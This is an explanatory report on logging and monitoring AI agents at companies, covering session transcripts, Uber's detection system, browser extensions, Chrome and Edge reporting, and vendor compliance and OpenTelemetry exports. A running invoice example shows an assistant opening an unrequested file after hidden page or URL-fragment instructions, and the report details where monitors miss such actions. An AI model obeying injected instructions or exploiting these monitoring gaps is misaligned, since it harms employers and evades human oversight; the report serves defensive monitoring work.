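Many agents already keep a record of their sessions on the user's computer. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) studied what an investigator could recover from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Gruber and Hilgert compared copies of a computer's disk taken before and after the agent performed various tasks.

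The session transcripts were the richest source, with the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, and some of the model's reasoning. An investigator can often trace an action to a user's message, a saved memory, a scheduled task or the model's own earlier reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate.

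Even a good transcript is incomplete and can be misleading. OpenClaw doesn't keep the assembled prompt, and the memory and settings files that went into it may have changed by the time anyone checks them. OpenClaw stores only the reasoning that the model's provider chooses to return, which for current Claude and Gemini models is a summary. A subagent's transcript can also show the main agent's instructions under the "user" role, although no person wrote them.

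A transcript is also an ordinary file that someone could alter. Investigators can compare it with OpenClaw's separate runtime logs, and a logged tool call that is missing from the transcript suggests tampering. But OpenClaw deletes log files more than a day old, so investigators have to collect them quickly.

Uber routinely collects agent transcripts. Its sensor reads the local records of Cursor, Cline and Claude Code once an hour, taking an average of 0.182 seconds per run, according to Li and colleagues. The system has reached more than 7,200 machines and processes over 10,000 sessions a day. Language models compare what each user asked for with what the agent did. If someone asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads login keys and contacts an outside server, the mismatch is visible in the transcript.

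This context didn't make the alerts reliable. Uber's analysts judged 49% of the alerts they reviewed to be false positives, often from long sessions with large amounts of code. Another 17% correctly detected activity that was harmless, mostly by the company's security testers, and 34% were true positives. On the researchers' benchmark, the system raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks and caught 28 of 42 attacks. The production figures are a better guide to the workload a company should expect.

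Hourly collection can also be too late. Uber found hundreds of exposed credentials, but many had already left the company by the time the system raised an alert. Uber then added a check that runs inside the agent's software and can stop a prompt before it is sent. Some companies can get session records from the vendor instead of the laptop. *TrendAI adds Claude session visibility for security teams* (Veloso, 2026) describes this for Claude Code and Cowork.

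The files that help an investigator can also help an intruder. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) presents a toolkit from the security company SpecterOps that finds the files Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity leave on a computer. The agents' transcripts can contain passwords, internal addresses, and details of how a company deploys its software. Other files hold login tokens or list the services an agent can reach. Kramer notes that this material is easier to read than the credentials a browser stores.

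SpecterOps suggests that defenders first list these files, with their owners and permissions, without opening them, and then monitor which programs read them. Monitoring reads takes some setup because standard monitoring often records only changes. On Windows, a company has to turn on auditing for the relevant folders. On Linux, recording every read can produce a very large number of events.

Transcripts are probably the most practical way for a company to learn why its coding agents acted as they did, since the agents already write them. But the company has to protect the transcripts, including any central copy, as carefully as the passwords they may contain. Uber removes secrets where it can and lets only security staff read the records.

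### The reason for each step in the invoice example

Sophos's main types of alert probably wouldn't fire in the invoice example, because the assistant starts no shell, reads no stored passwords and installs nothing. Sysmon wouldn't record the assistant opening `purchases.xlsx`. If the company switched on Windows auditing for the Suppliers folder, Windows would record the time, the employee's account, the file and the program that opened it.

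The employee named that file in the request, so opening it was expected, but the audit record wouldn't include the request. If the assistant had also opened `contracts.xlsx`, Windows would have recorded a second event of the same kind, whether the employee had asked for the contract in a follow-up message, the supplier's page had contained an instruction to open it, or the model had decided that the contract would help with the comparison.

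| Source of evidence | What it would add about `contracts.xlsx` |
|---|---|
| Sysmon | Nothing |
| Windows file auditing | The program that opened it, when, and under whose account |
| A tool like AgentSight, if one worked with this browser | The model's request for the file, and the text the laptop had sent to the model beforehand |
| A transcript, if the assistant kept one on the laptop | The employee's messages and the agent's tool calls, probably with the page text it received |

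Zheng et al. and Bao et al. tested coding agents, so it isn't clear how well their methods would work in a busy browser. If this assistant kept its chat history in the browser's storage, as HARPA and Copilot did, and that history included the supplier's page, the analyst could search it for mentions of the contract.

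## What can be seen from inside the browser?

An endpoint sensor records a browser assistant's actions as the browser's own. Software inside the browser can see more, including the page, the full address and the other tabs. But browsers also isolate extensions from one another, which protects an assistant from a monitoring tool just as it protects a password manager from a malicious extension.

### What can one extension read of another?

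A Chrome or Edge extension can have three parts that matter for monitoring. Content scripts run inside web pages. A background worker has no page of its own and typically makes the extension's network requests. A side panel is an extension page shown next to the website, where an employee usually types to an assistant. *Message Passing and Security Considerations in Chrome Extensions* (Mooney, 2019) describes how content scripts and the extension's long-running backend exchange messages.

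According to Google's *Content scripts*, a browser extension's content scripts can read the details of a page, change it, and pass information to the rest of the extension. The extension needs permission for the site to do this. Its developer can request access to a fixed list of sites, which may cover the whole web, or temporary access to the current tab when the user clicks the extension's button. An extension with access to every site can read nearly any page the employee opens, including webmail. It can also read text hidden from view and the full URL, including its fragment.

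Each extension's content scripts run in a private environment called an "isolated world". In Google's example, a page and an extension each have a variable called `greeting`. One click on a button produces both "hello, Bob." and "hola, Roberto." because neither script can overwrite the other's variable. An older version of Google's *Content scripts* adds that other extensions can't access this environment either. Two extensions can therefore share a page without sharing their own data.

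Chrome also generally prevents extensions from accessing each other's side panels and background workers, or seeing each other's network requests. The Gemini and Copilot panels are part of the browser, so an extension normally can't run scripts in them. A security extension may therefore have a complete copy of the page an assistant read but no record of the question the employee asked about it.

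A chatbot in an ordinary tab, by contrast, is a web page, so an extension with permission for the site can read a request as the employee types it. If the developer runs the extension's content script in the page's own JavaScript environment instead of the isolated one, the script can also observe the network requests that the page sends. Security extensions can therefore monitor these chatbots much better than they can monitor assistants that work from a panel.

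### Three places to put a monitor

A company can monitor browser activity by installing a security extension in its employees' browsers, or by centrally managing ordinary Chrome or Edge and using the reporting and data loss prevention (DLP) that come with them. It can instead require employees to use a separate, dedicated enterprise browser for work.

| What the company wants to record | Security extension | Managed Chrome or Edge | Dedicated enterprise browser |
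|---|---|---|---|
| The typed request | Yes in a web chatbot; generally not in another assistant's panel | Edge can check text typed into common AI sites; Chrome's documented events cover pastes and uploads | Possible on web pages; for panels, it depends on the product |
| The page text an assistant takes | The same page, but not the assistant's selection from it | Not among Chrome's documented events; Edge can apply DLP rules when Copilot uses the data | The same page; the selection only if the browser's own assistant makes it |
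| The assembled prompt | No, for an assistant in a panel | Not among Chrome's documented events | Possible for the browser's own assistant, if the vendor records it |
| The resulting clicks | Many of them, often without showing who clicked | Some results of clicks, such as downloads | Possible, but attribution depends on the assistant |

The entries for the dedicated browser describe what its design allows. Because the vendor controls the whole program, it could record far more than an extension can, but a buyer would have to test a given product to find out what it keeps.

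A monitor's copy of a page may differ from what the assistant read. According to Google, a content script by default starts once the page's structure is complete and runs only in the main page, not in pages embedded within it. A monitor with these settings could miss text that the assistant read in an embedded invoice viewer. It could also record 200,000 characters of a page from which the assistant took only 50,000.

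Clicks are ambiguous too. Browsers mark an event as artificial if a script on the page created it, but an assistant that uses the browser's own input controls can produce events that look like the employee's. The monitor would then record a click on "Send" at 10:06, but not whether the employee or the assistant made it.

### What Chrome reports about Gemini

Google's *Chrome log events* lists what managed browsers can report to administrators. The basic events include visits to unsafe sites, reused passwords and newly installed extensions. With Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid upgrade, Chrome can also scan what an employee uploads, downloads, prints or pastes, and log any match with a DLP rule. For a paste, the record can include the page the text came from, so it could show, for example, that someone copied customer data from a sales system into a chatbot.

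None of the listed events records a message to Gemini, the page text Gemini reads, or a click Gemini makes. The DLP events depend on an employee moving data in one of a few ways, and an assistant can read a page without any of them. Chrome can log the paste when an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot, but there is no paste to log when the employee asks an assistant in the side panel to summarise the same contract.

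Google keeps separate records of Gemini use. When it introduced Gemini in Chrome to Workspace customers, Google (2025) said that usage would count as part of the Gemini app in administrators' reports. Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* describes the audit log for Gemini across Workspace, which goes back up to 180 days. The main fields for each event are the action, the application, a broad category such as "summarize", and the part of the interface where the action began. No field contains the prompt. Chrome isn't among the applications listed, so a question typed in its side panel probably appears as use of the Gemini app, without any record of which page it concerned.

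The conversation may be stored elsewhere. Google's privacy guidance, updated in October 2026, says that the Gemini app, which includes Gemini in Chrome, keeps prompts and responses for 18 months by default. Administrators can choose three or 36 months, or turn history off, in which case Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours. But in *AI-powered workflows* (Rafa, 2026), a question-and-answer thread on a Google community site, a community manager says that Google does not "retain your enterprise data". The guidance is more specific and should take precedence. In June, Google (2026) added retention rules and holds for the Gemini app "on web and mobile" to Vault, its tool for legal searches. A company that relies on Vault should check whether these cover chats in Chrome's Gemini panel.

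When asked whether DLP applies to interactions with Gemini, Google says that existing controls apply to Gemini's output when someone inserts it into an email or document. Those controls could stop an employee from emailing a summary of a confidential file, but they don't check what went into the prompt. Gemini also looks for malicious content before it performs an action and notifies the user if it finds any, so a security team may depend on the employee to pass the warning on.

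### What Chrome reports about other assistants

Chrome's extension telemetry fills one gap left by endpoint tools. Google says that with Premium, Chrome can record which remote hosts extensions contact, how they read cookies, and when they open, change or close tabs. It also records file names and hashes for extensions from outside the Chrome Web Store. This telemetry could show that an assistant extension, rather than an employee chatting in a tab, contacted a model provider.

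Still and Berschadski (2026), in *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google's enterprise platforms*, write that the data can go to Google's security product and other SIEMs, and that it helps IT teams respond to "anomalous agent activity". The documented signals provide little basis for such a response. They could expose an assistant that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar server, but they could miss one that follows an injected instruction while contacting only its usual provider.

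Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* from March 2026 describe a planned addition that would come closer by reporting when an extension injects code into a page or accesses the page's data in a risky way. A preview is due in Chrome 148. Such a record could show that an assistant read the salary page, but Chrome filters these signals to protect performance, so a missing event wouldn't prove that the assistant didn't read it.

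The same release notes announce a report on the use of generative AI and other online services. It counts visits, browser profiles and browsers for 60 predefined sites, and gives access to events in which sensitive content moved. The report is useful for finding popular chatbots, but it could undercount the use of assistants, because an employee who uses one only from a panel may never visit its site.

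### What Edge reports about Copilot

Microsoft's Edge for Business can check text typed directly into a web application or AI prompt, initially for services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to The Hacker News' *Inline Data Protection* (2025). Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) says that Purview, the company's data-protection service, can audit or block sensitive prompts and uploads on common consumer AI sites and send the employee to Copilot instead. These Purview controls require an eligible work account but no browser extension.

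Microsoft's *Protect your enterprise from shadow AI and more announcements at RSAC 2026* (2026) says that a company's existing browser DLP policies apply when Copilot uses data. This includes questions that draw on up to 30 open tabs and tasks in Agent Mode, in which Copilot acts on pages. As documented, this is better than Chrome's approach, because the check applies when the assistant takes the data, before anyone pastes its answer somewhere.

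A DLP check is still a poor substitute for a record of the prompt, because it looks for material that matches a rule, such as a card number. An instruction hidden in a supplier's page contains no sensitive data, so it can pass without triggering an alert. Microsoft's announcements also describe how the feature should work, and none gives an error rate.

### Limiting where an assistant can act

Administrators can also restrict assistants in advance, which reduces how much there is to monitor:

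| Assistant | Controls for administrators |
|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | On or off for the organisation; lists of allowed and blocked sites; permissions by role on some Enterprise plans |
| Gemini in Chrome | On or off; separate policies for "auto browse", which carries out tasks on pages, with allowed and blocked addresses |
| Copilot in Edge | Separate controls for individual AI features; Agent Mode works only on approved sites |

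Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive list of allowed sites. The list applies to both the extension and the browser built into Cowork, and it restricts only Claude. In the built-in browser, an employee can still open a blocked page by typing its address, but Claude's tools are disabled there. Another Chrome policy limits which Claude organisation the extension can be used with, which helps keep personal accounts out. The extension is on by default for most Team and Enterprise customers, so a company may already have it without having chosen to.

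Google's help page *Gemini in Chrome* says that auto browse isn't available to managed users, but the page is probably out of date, since Still and Berschadski announced in April that administrators could switch the feature on for eligible Workspace users in the United States. Auto browse pauses for the user's confirmation before steps such as buying something or sending an email. A Google community manager says in Rafa's thread that it won't carry out administrative actions in Google's Admin console.

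Edge has similar safeguards. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) says that employees see a visual cue when Agent Mode is running and can interrupt it. Microsoft's *Edge for Business* describes "browsing with Copilot" as a limited preview that blocks access to passwords and payment details.

A list of approved sites works well for keeping an assistant off unknown pages, but it does little about text from outsiders on approved sites. Employees might reasonably want help with webmail, a support queue or a supplier's portal, where outsiders write much of the content.

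Some companies may have to switch an assistant off altogether. As of October 2026, Google says that Gemini in Chrome isn't covered by its ISO, SOC or FedRAMP certifications, or by its agreement for health data under the US law HIPAA, although the Gemini web app is.

### When the extension is the problem

An assistant that reads pages needs access to them, so a useful AI extension needs much the same permissions as spyware. Vekaria and colleagues found that even popular assistants can send far more data than they need to answer a question.

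LayerX's *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2025* gives an idea of how common such extensions are, using public data from extension stores and usage data from LayerX's customers. Of the employees covered, 99% had at least one extension and 52% had more than ten. Over 20% had a generative AI extension, and 58% of those extensions had permissions that LayerX considers high risk. LayerX sells browser security, and its customers aren't a random sample of companies. The 58% figure reflects what the extensions could do, and many of them may need those permissions to work.

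Browsers install extension updates automatically, which makes the risk harder to judge. An extension can change its behavior after a company has reviewed it, often without asking the employee anything if it needs no new permissions. In December 2025, Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million Chrome users, had been collecting users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. An update in July 2025 had added the collection and switched it on by default, and it ran even when the VPN was off.

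OX Security reported a related case the same month, in which two extensions with about 900,000 users between them imitated a genuine AI sidebar and sent users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to an outside server. In both cases the chatbots ran in ordinary tabs, where an extension with permission can read the page.

The barrier around built-in assistants has failed too. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found a flaw that let an extension with fairly ordinary permissions run its own code inside Chrome's Gemini panel and use some of the panel's privileges. Google fixed it in January 2026. Such flaws aren't a dependable way for a security extension to monitor Gemini, but they mean a company can't assume the panel will always keep extensions out.

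Administrators can automatically block extensions above a chosen risk score, according to the Google release notes. The scores come from Spin.AI and LayerX, which gives LayerX a further commercial interest in how companies judge extensions. Administrators can also block whole Chrome Web Store categories, except for extensions the company has approved or force-installed. Still and Berschadski add that administrators can now remove an extension remotely. A short list of approved extensions is simpler and probably safer than a risk score, but the company still has to monitor changes to those extensions.

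### Is the browser the right place to monitor?

Leland (2026), in *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line*, argues for monitoring inside the browser because the "vast majority" of AI activity happens there and it is where companies have the least visibility. Leland is an executive at Island, which sells an enterprise browser. A monitor in the browser can distinguish a work account from a personal one on the same service, and can apply a policy before sensitive data leaves the tab.

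The second point is stronger, because Edge's check on typed text can stop a prompt before it becomes network traffic, and the check works wherever the laptop is. But Leland gives no figure for the share of AI activity that happens in browsers, and overstates the weakness of other tools. For example, an inspecting proxy can also read many of these prompts.

Leland concedes that desktop applications and code editors move some activity out of the browser, and says that coverage should start in the browser and extend further. This order makes sense for an accounts department that works in webmail and online portals. It should probably be reversed for software developers, because coding agents such as Claude Code can do most of their work without opening a browser.

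Adding another privileged component also creates a security risk. A security extension that watches every page can read the employee's email, medical portal and bank account. If someone compromises its publisher, the next automatic update could turn it into spyware with the same access. A dedicated browser also gives one vendor this access, and it helps only if employees can't do the same work in another browser.

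Managed Chrome and Edge have an advantage here because they already have all this access. Most companies should start by turning on the browser's own reporting, restricting extensions, and limiting the sites where assistants may act. In Rafa's thread, Google's staff advise running Chrome's data protections in audit mode before blocking anything. This would also show how many ordinary tasks a rule would interrupt. A security extension is worth adding if it meets a specific need that the browser doesn't, such as reading prompts typed into chatbots that Edge's check doesn't cover. For that, the extension needs access to fewer sites than it would to monitor everything.

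Security teams will have to repeat their tests whichever option they choose, because each Chrome release can change what an assistant reads or what the browser reports. Chrome moved from a four-week to a two-week release cycle in September 2026, according to the schedule in Google's release notes.

### The invoice example inside the browser

Suppose the employee in the invoice example uses managed Chrome with Premium and extension telemetry, and the company has installed a security extension with access to all sites. The assistant is an extension from a different vendor.

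| Event | Security extension | Chrome's documented reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Employee opens the supplier's link | The full address with its fragment, and the page's text, including hidden text | Nothing, unless the address matches a rule or looks unsafe |
| Employee types the request in the assistant's panel | Nothing | Nothing |
| Assistant reads the page | Nothing about the reading itself | Possibly an access event, if the planned telemetry is available and classes the reading as risky |
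| Assistant calls the model four times | Nothing | The model provider's host name, linked to the assistant |
| Assistant lists the folder and opens `purchases.xlsx` | Nothing | No upload event, if the assistant doesn't put the file into a web page |
| Assistant displays the comparison | Nothing | Nothing |

Monitoring from inside the browser adds the most in the first row. The security extension could record a HashJack instruction in the URL fragment when the page opened, without decrypting any traffic. An analyst could also search the saved page for hidden instructions.

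Neither monitor would show that the assistant had put the fragment or the hidden text into its prompt. If the assistant had then opened `contracts.xlsx`, the analyst would have a suspicious sentence on the supplier's page and a connection to the model provider a few seconds later, but the browser would have no record of the request or the second file.

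## What do agent vendors already log?

The browser's own reports usually don't record a request typed into an assistant's side panel, but the vendor receives it. Vendors give business customers some of this information in two ways. A company can fetch stored conversations from the vendor's servers through a compliance interface. The agent can also export events as it works, using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs, metrics and traces from software. The company chooses the collector that receives these events and can forward them to its SIEM.

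Most of these records cover the conversation between the employee and the agent, not the full prompt the model received.

### How Cowork sessions became retrievable

In early 2026, Anthropic left Cowork out of its audit logs and its Compliance API, the interface companies use to retrieve Claude chats for audits and legal searches. A company could retrieve a chat in which an employee had pasted a contract, but not a Cowork session in which the same employee had shared a whole folder of them.

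In August, Anthropic extended its Compliance API, in beta, to Claude Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, and to Claude Code in the terminal and the desktop app. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says that the change "closes a gap" for customers on the Enterprise plan. For each session, these customers can retrieve a transcript of the prompts, responses and content of web and MCP tool calls, along with the user's verified identity and the time of each message.

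The beta excludes:

- Claude Code on the web
- Claude Code used through the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers
- Sessions that run on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry

A company that buys Claude through one of those three cloud services therefore gets no transcripts this way. The announcement also doesn't mention tools that read files on the laptop, so a company would need to check whether a spreadsheet from a connected folder appears in the transcript. It doesn't mention the Chrome extension either, so sessions in the extension's classic side panel may not be covered.

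### What Cowork reports as it works

Cowork's OpenTelemetry export is available on Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. It sends nothing until an administrator enters a collector's address, then reports each request, tool call, permission decision and call to the model.

All the events that follow from one request share an identifier, `prompt.id`. Endpoint records lack this link, so EDR software might show that one agent ran ten commands but not that all ten followed from the same request.

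The permission events show whether the user approved or rejected an action, or whether an existing setting decided. If the user lets Cowork approve actions automatically, a classifier checks them, and the event can include the classifier's verdict. Anthropic lists "allow", "block" and two values for checks that produced no verdict. Cowork also rejects the action in those two cases, so a sudden rise in rejections may only mean the classifier had an outage.

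Current versions of the desktop app send only metadata by default, not the text of requests, replies or tool arguments. The metadata includes the paths of connected folders and, for users with Anthropic accounts, email addresses. Folder names can be sensitive, and an error message from the model's interface can repeat part of the request that caused it.

To include content, the company sets a key called `otlpContentCapture` on each device. Its five categories include `userPrompts`, `assistantResponses` and `toolDetails`, which covers commands, file paths and web addresses. Some older versions of the app send content when the key isn't set. An empty list, written `[]`, prevents this, but the app treats an empty string as unset. An administrator who uses an empty string could therefore receive employees' prompts from laptops that haven't updated.

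The key doesn't affect sessions that employees start on the web or a phone, or scheduled tasks in the cloud. These send only metadata. Enterprise customers, but not Team customers, can get the text of web and phone sessions from the Compliance API.

### Which Claude Code setting records the whole prompt?

Claude Code has its own OpenTelemetry export, which a company has to configure separately from Cowork's. It is also off by default, and Anthropic provides a separate setting for each kind of content:

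| Setting | What it adds | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Basic export only | Length of each request, tool activity, permission decisions, token counts | No text from requests, replies or files |
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The submitted request, and the replies unless the company turns those off | Nothing the tools read |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands, file paths, web addresses and other arguments | Shortens many long arguments |
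| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | File contents, command output and results from web and MCP tools | Needs tracing, which is in beta; cuts each item at 60 KB by default; omits images, PDFs and failed calls |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | The complete request to the model, and its response | Cuts each at 60 KB by default unless Claude Code saves them as files; omits the model's extended thinking |

The settings for prompts, tool details and tool content don't capture the assembled prompt, even when all three are on. They leave out the system prompt, the tool definitions and the reminders that Claude Code inserts. They also don't show exactly which earlier messages were still in the prompt at a given call. For example, when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, the basic export records the approximate number of tokens before and after, but not the text that replaced the original.

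Of the settings intended for normal use, only the last records the whole request. A debugging mode called detailed beta tracing exports the new messages, tool results and reminders in each request, and the complete system prompt when it changes, so an analyst could piece together much of the prompt. But Anthropic advises against using this mode in production and must approve its use in interactive terminal sessions. The mode also truncates long items, and its format may change.

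A company that logs request bodies still has to choose how to store them. If Claude Code puts them in the event stream, one 50,000-character page uses most of the default 60 KB limit. If it saves them as files on the device, they are complete, but a separate program has to collect them. The files can also take up a lot of space because each one repeats the conversation so far. If a prompt grows by 10 KB at each of 100 calls, the last request is 1 MB, and all 100 together take up about 50 MB.

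Recent versions also write an index that links each response to its request and to the matching message in the session transcript. An investigator can use it to trace a suspicious action in the transcript to the prompt that came just before it. Like the prompts in a gateway's log, this prompt lacks anything the provider added after the request left the device.

Without any text, a company can still estimate how large each prompt was:

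prompt tokens = `input_tokens` + `cache_read_tokens` + `cache_creation_tokens`

`input_tokens` alone can greatly understate the size of a prompt, because it excludes tokens that the provider reads from or writes to its cache. If an agent resends a conversation of 40,000 tokens with 500 new ones, `input_tokens` might show only the 500.

Some event names and values are also easy to misread. Claude Code logs a `user_prompt` event even for turns that it starts by itself, so the event doesn't prove that a person typed anything. When a developer chooses "don't ask again" in an interactive session, the log attributes that approval to the user, but it attributes later approvals under the same rule to `config`. An analyst may therefore have to search for a much earlier decision to find out who allowed an action.

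The available events also change. Anthropic has withdrawn `safety_event`, which could show the check that had refused an action, so a detection rule built on it would no longer find anything. The remaining permission events show that Claude Code refused an action, but not always why.

### What changed when OpenAI retired Atlas

Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, produced no Compliance API logs and didn't connect to a SIEM or to legal search tools, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*. OpenAI already offered compliance records for ChatGPT, so whether a company could audit an employee's work depended on which OpenAI product the employee had used.

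That page now describes a discontinued product. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) reports that the extension can now read open tabs, fill in forms and send messages, and that the Chrome Web Store listed seven million users in October.

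Coverage of ChatGPT and Codex has meanwhile expanded. In a December 2025 update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), OpenAI announced that the Compliance API had become part of a broader platform, which makes log files available within minutes. OpenAI introduced a new log of conversation messages in March 2026 and removed the old way of retrieving them in June. A company that hadn't updated its connection by then may have stopped receiving messages.

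The platform is available only to Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to download them continuously. Chats that employees lock with a PIN still appear in the logs.

OpenAI's *Governance* lists the data logged for Codex as prompt text, responses, token usage and identifiers for the user, time and model. Elastic, which offers a connector for these logs, also lists Codex tool calls, requests to connected apps and the results they return. Since September, the audit logs have included changes that administrators make through the Codex policy interface, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

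It is less clear how much of the Chrome extension's activity reaches these logs. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* says the company keeps no separate, complete record of what the extension does in Chrome and stores browser activity only when it becomes part of the Codex conversation, for instance as page text, a screenshot or a tool call. Digital Matters reports the same policy for the ChatGPT extension.

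Browser tasks start in a Codex or ChatGPT Work chat, so their prompts and at least some of their tool calls probably appear in the compliance logs. That would be a clear improvement on Atlas. But OpenAI doesn't mention page text or screenshots in its list of Codex exports, so customers may not receive them even if OpenAI stores them. A company can check whether page text is included by having the agent read a harmless test page and searching the exported logs for a distinctive phrase from it.

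Codex can also send OpenTelemetry events to a company's collector. Pydantic, whose Logfire service can receive these events, tells users to expect `[REDACTED]` in place of the request's text. But the event for a tool result has a field for the tool's output, so the export could hide what the developer typed and still include the contents of a file the agent read.

OpenAI's Computer History, available to Enterprise customers on macOS, records an employee's interactions with selected apps and websites. It is meant to add context to ChatGPT and Codex prompts, not to serve as an audit log. It is off by default, and employees who use it can delete entries.

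### The records compared

The table shows what a company can get from the main Anthropic and OpenAI records:

| | Cowork's OpenTelemetry export | Claude Code's OpenTelemetry export | Anthropic's Compliance API (Cowork and Claude Code) | OpenAI's compliance logs (ChatGPT and Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | If switched on | If switched on | Yes | Yes |
| Model response | If switched on | If switched on | Yes | Yes |
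| Tool calls | Activity always; arguments if switched on | Activity always; arguments if switched on | Web and MCP tools | Codex tool calls; requests to connected apps |
| File paths | Connected folders always; files if switched on | If switched on | Not listed | Not listed separately; may appear in Codex tool calls |
| Page content | Not in the prompt, response or tool-detail categories | With tool content or request bodies | Content of web tool calls | Results from connected apps; web pages not listed |
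| Full assembled prompt | Not in the prompt, response or tool-detail categories | With request bodies | Not listed | Not listed |
| On by default | No | No | The company has to enable access and retrieve the records | The company has to create a key and retrieve the logs |
| Main exclusions | Individual plans; content from web and phone sessions | Cloud sessions may need separate configuration | Plans other than Enterprise; the sessions excluded from the beta | Plans other than Enterprise and Edu |

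Google's Gemini audit log contains less than any of these and has no field for the prompt. Microsoft's data-protection checks on Copilot in Edge look for sensitive material, but they can't replace a record of the prompt.

A company that uses GitHub Copilot or Perplexity's Comet should ask the vendor for a sample record of a real task. The sample should include a page or file that the agent read, because a vendor that logs only the user's typed request could truthfully say that it logs prompts.

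### The invoice example in Cowork's log

Suppose the employee gives the invoice task to Cowork in the desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely*, Cowork uses its built-in browser by default, unless the employee already has Claude in Chrome. The company has set up the OpenTelemetry export:

| Event | Default export | With prompts, responses and tool details switched on |
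|---|---|---|
| Employee submits the request | Time, the employee's email address and the path of the Suppliers folder | The 12 words as well |
| Agent calls the model four times | Model, token counts, estimated cost and duration of each call | The same |
| Agent reads the page | A tool ran, whether it succeeded, and how long it took | The tool's arguments, which may be the page's address or only a tab number |
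| Agent lists the folder | The same kind of record | The folder's path, if the tool received it as an argument |
| Agent opens the spreadsheet | The same kind of record, plus whether the employee or a setting allowed it | The path of `purchases.xlsx` |
| Agent gives its answer | A response without its text | The finished comparison |

If the agent also opened `contracts.xlsx`, the more detailed export would show that file's path with the `prompt.id` of the request that led to it. The analyst could read the request and see that the employee had named only `purchases.xlsx`. If the employee had asked for the contract in a follow-up message, the event would have that message's `prompt.id` instead.

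Either the supplier's page contained an instruction to open the contract, or the model opened it without one. The three kinds of content switched on here don't include the page's text, but an Enterprise customer might find it in the Compliance API transcript, which covers the content of web tool calls.

If the employee had done the same job in Claude Code with complete request bodies saved, the analyst could open the last request before the agent read `contracts.xlsx` and check whether the supplier's page contained the file's name. The saved requests would not include the model's extended thinking, which Claude Code removes regardless of the settings.

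## What should an agent's own log record?

An agent's own log can show which page or file supplied each part of a prompt if the software records each part's source before joining the parts. Most vendors' logs don't show this.

An investigator looking into an unexpected action has six questions, and the fields of a useful log follow from them:

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The employee, the device, the session and the request |
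| What did the model receive? | A list of the parts of the prompt, in order, for each model call |
| Where did each part come from? | Its web address, file path or tool; its author, if known; when the agent read it; and a way to check its text |
| What did the model decide? | The tool call with its arguments, or the answer |
| Who approved the action? | The person or standing rule, the time, and what the person saw on the screen |
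| What changed? | The command as it ran, its result, and any file, message or setting it affected |

Most published formats cover the model's decisions and their results reasonably well. Few cover the sources of the prompt.

### From a policy idea to a list of fields

Much of the policy discussion goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), which assesses three ways for outsiders to keep track of agents: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. The paper compares versions of each by how much they reveal and how intrusive they are, and discusses the risks of privacy loss and concentrated power.

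An activity log provides visibility, which Chan and colleagues distinguish from explainability, an account of why a system generated a particular output. The log can narrow down the possible reasons for an action, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as its reasoning, including how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Software can't observe that influence directly, but it can record that a page was in the prompt when the model chose an action. This is weaker evidence, though much easier to collect.

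*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the fields a good log should contain and describes provenance links as the most resource-intensive to record and search at scale.

### What do OpenTelemetry's conventions cover?

OpenTelemetry, which Cowork and Claude Code use to export events, has conventions for generative AI that give common names to details such as the model, token count and tool. A company can then search records from different agents in the same way. Each model call or tool call produces a span, a timed record of one operation.

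The conventions aren't final and field names may still change, so a company should record which version each agent uses. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they had the status "Development" there and no official release. Wang adds that the conventions include agent operations such as planning and running a tool, but a log contains these only if the agent's software reports them.

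OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the version published before the move, gives developers three options for prompts and replies:

- Record no content, which is the default.
- Put the content in the span itself. This suits test systems or small volumes of data.
- Store the content elsewhere and put a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, because the company can then control access to the content separately. That version doesn't define a common format for the references.

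If a developer records content, the messages appear in the order the agent sent them, each with a role such as "user" or "tool". In OpenTelemetry's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool, and the tool returns "rainy, 57°F". An ID links the result to the call that produced it.

A log that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions can trace a piece of text to a tool, but not always to its source. A browser assistant's page-reading tool might receive only a tab number, so the log wouldn't show which page it read. For document searches, the conventions call for at least an ID and a relevance score for each document returned, but they have no general field for the source of each part of a message. If the agent's code has already joined a web page and the employee's request into one string, the log records that string as a single piece of text, just as a gateway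 would.

Companies also need to check how each product counts tokens. OpenTelemetry's input total should include cached tokens, while Claude Code's own `input_tokens` field excludes them. A search that adds cached tokens to both would count them twice in the OpenTelemetry total.

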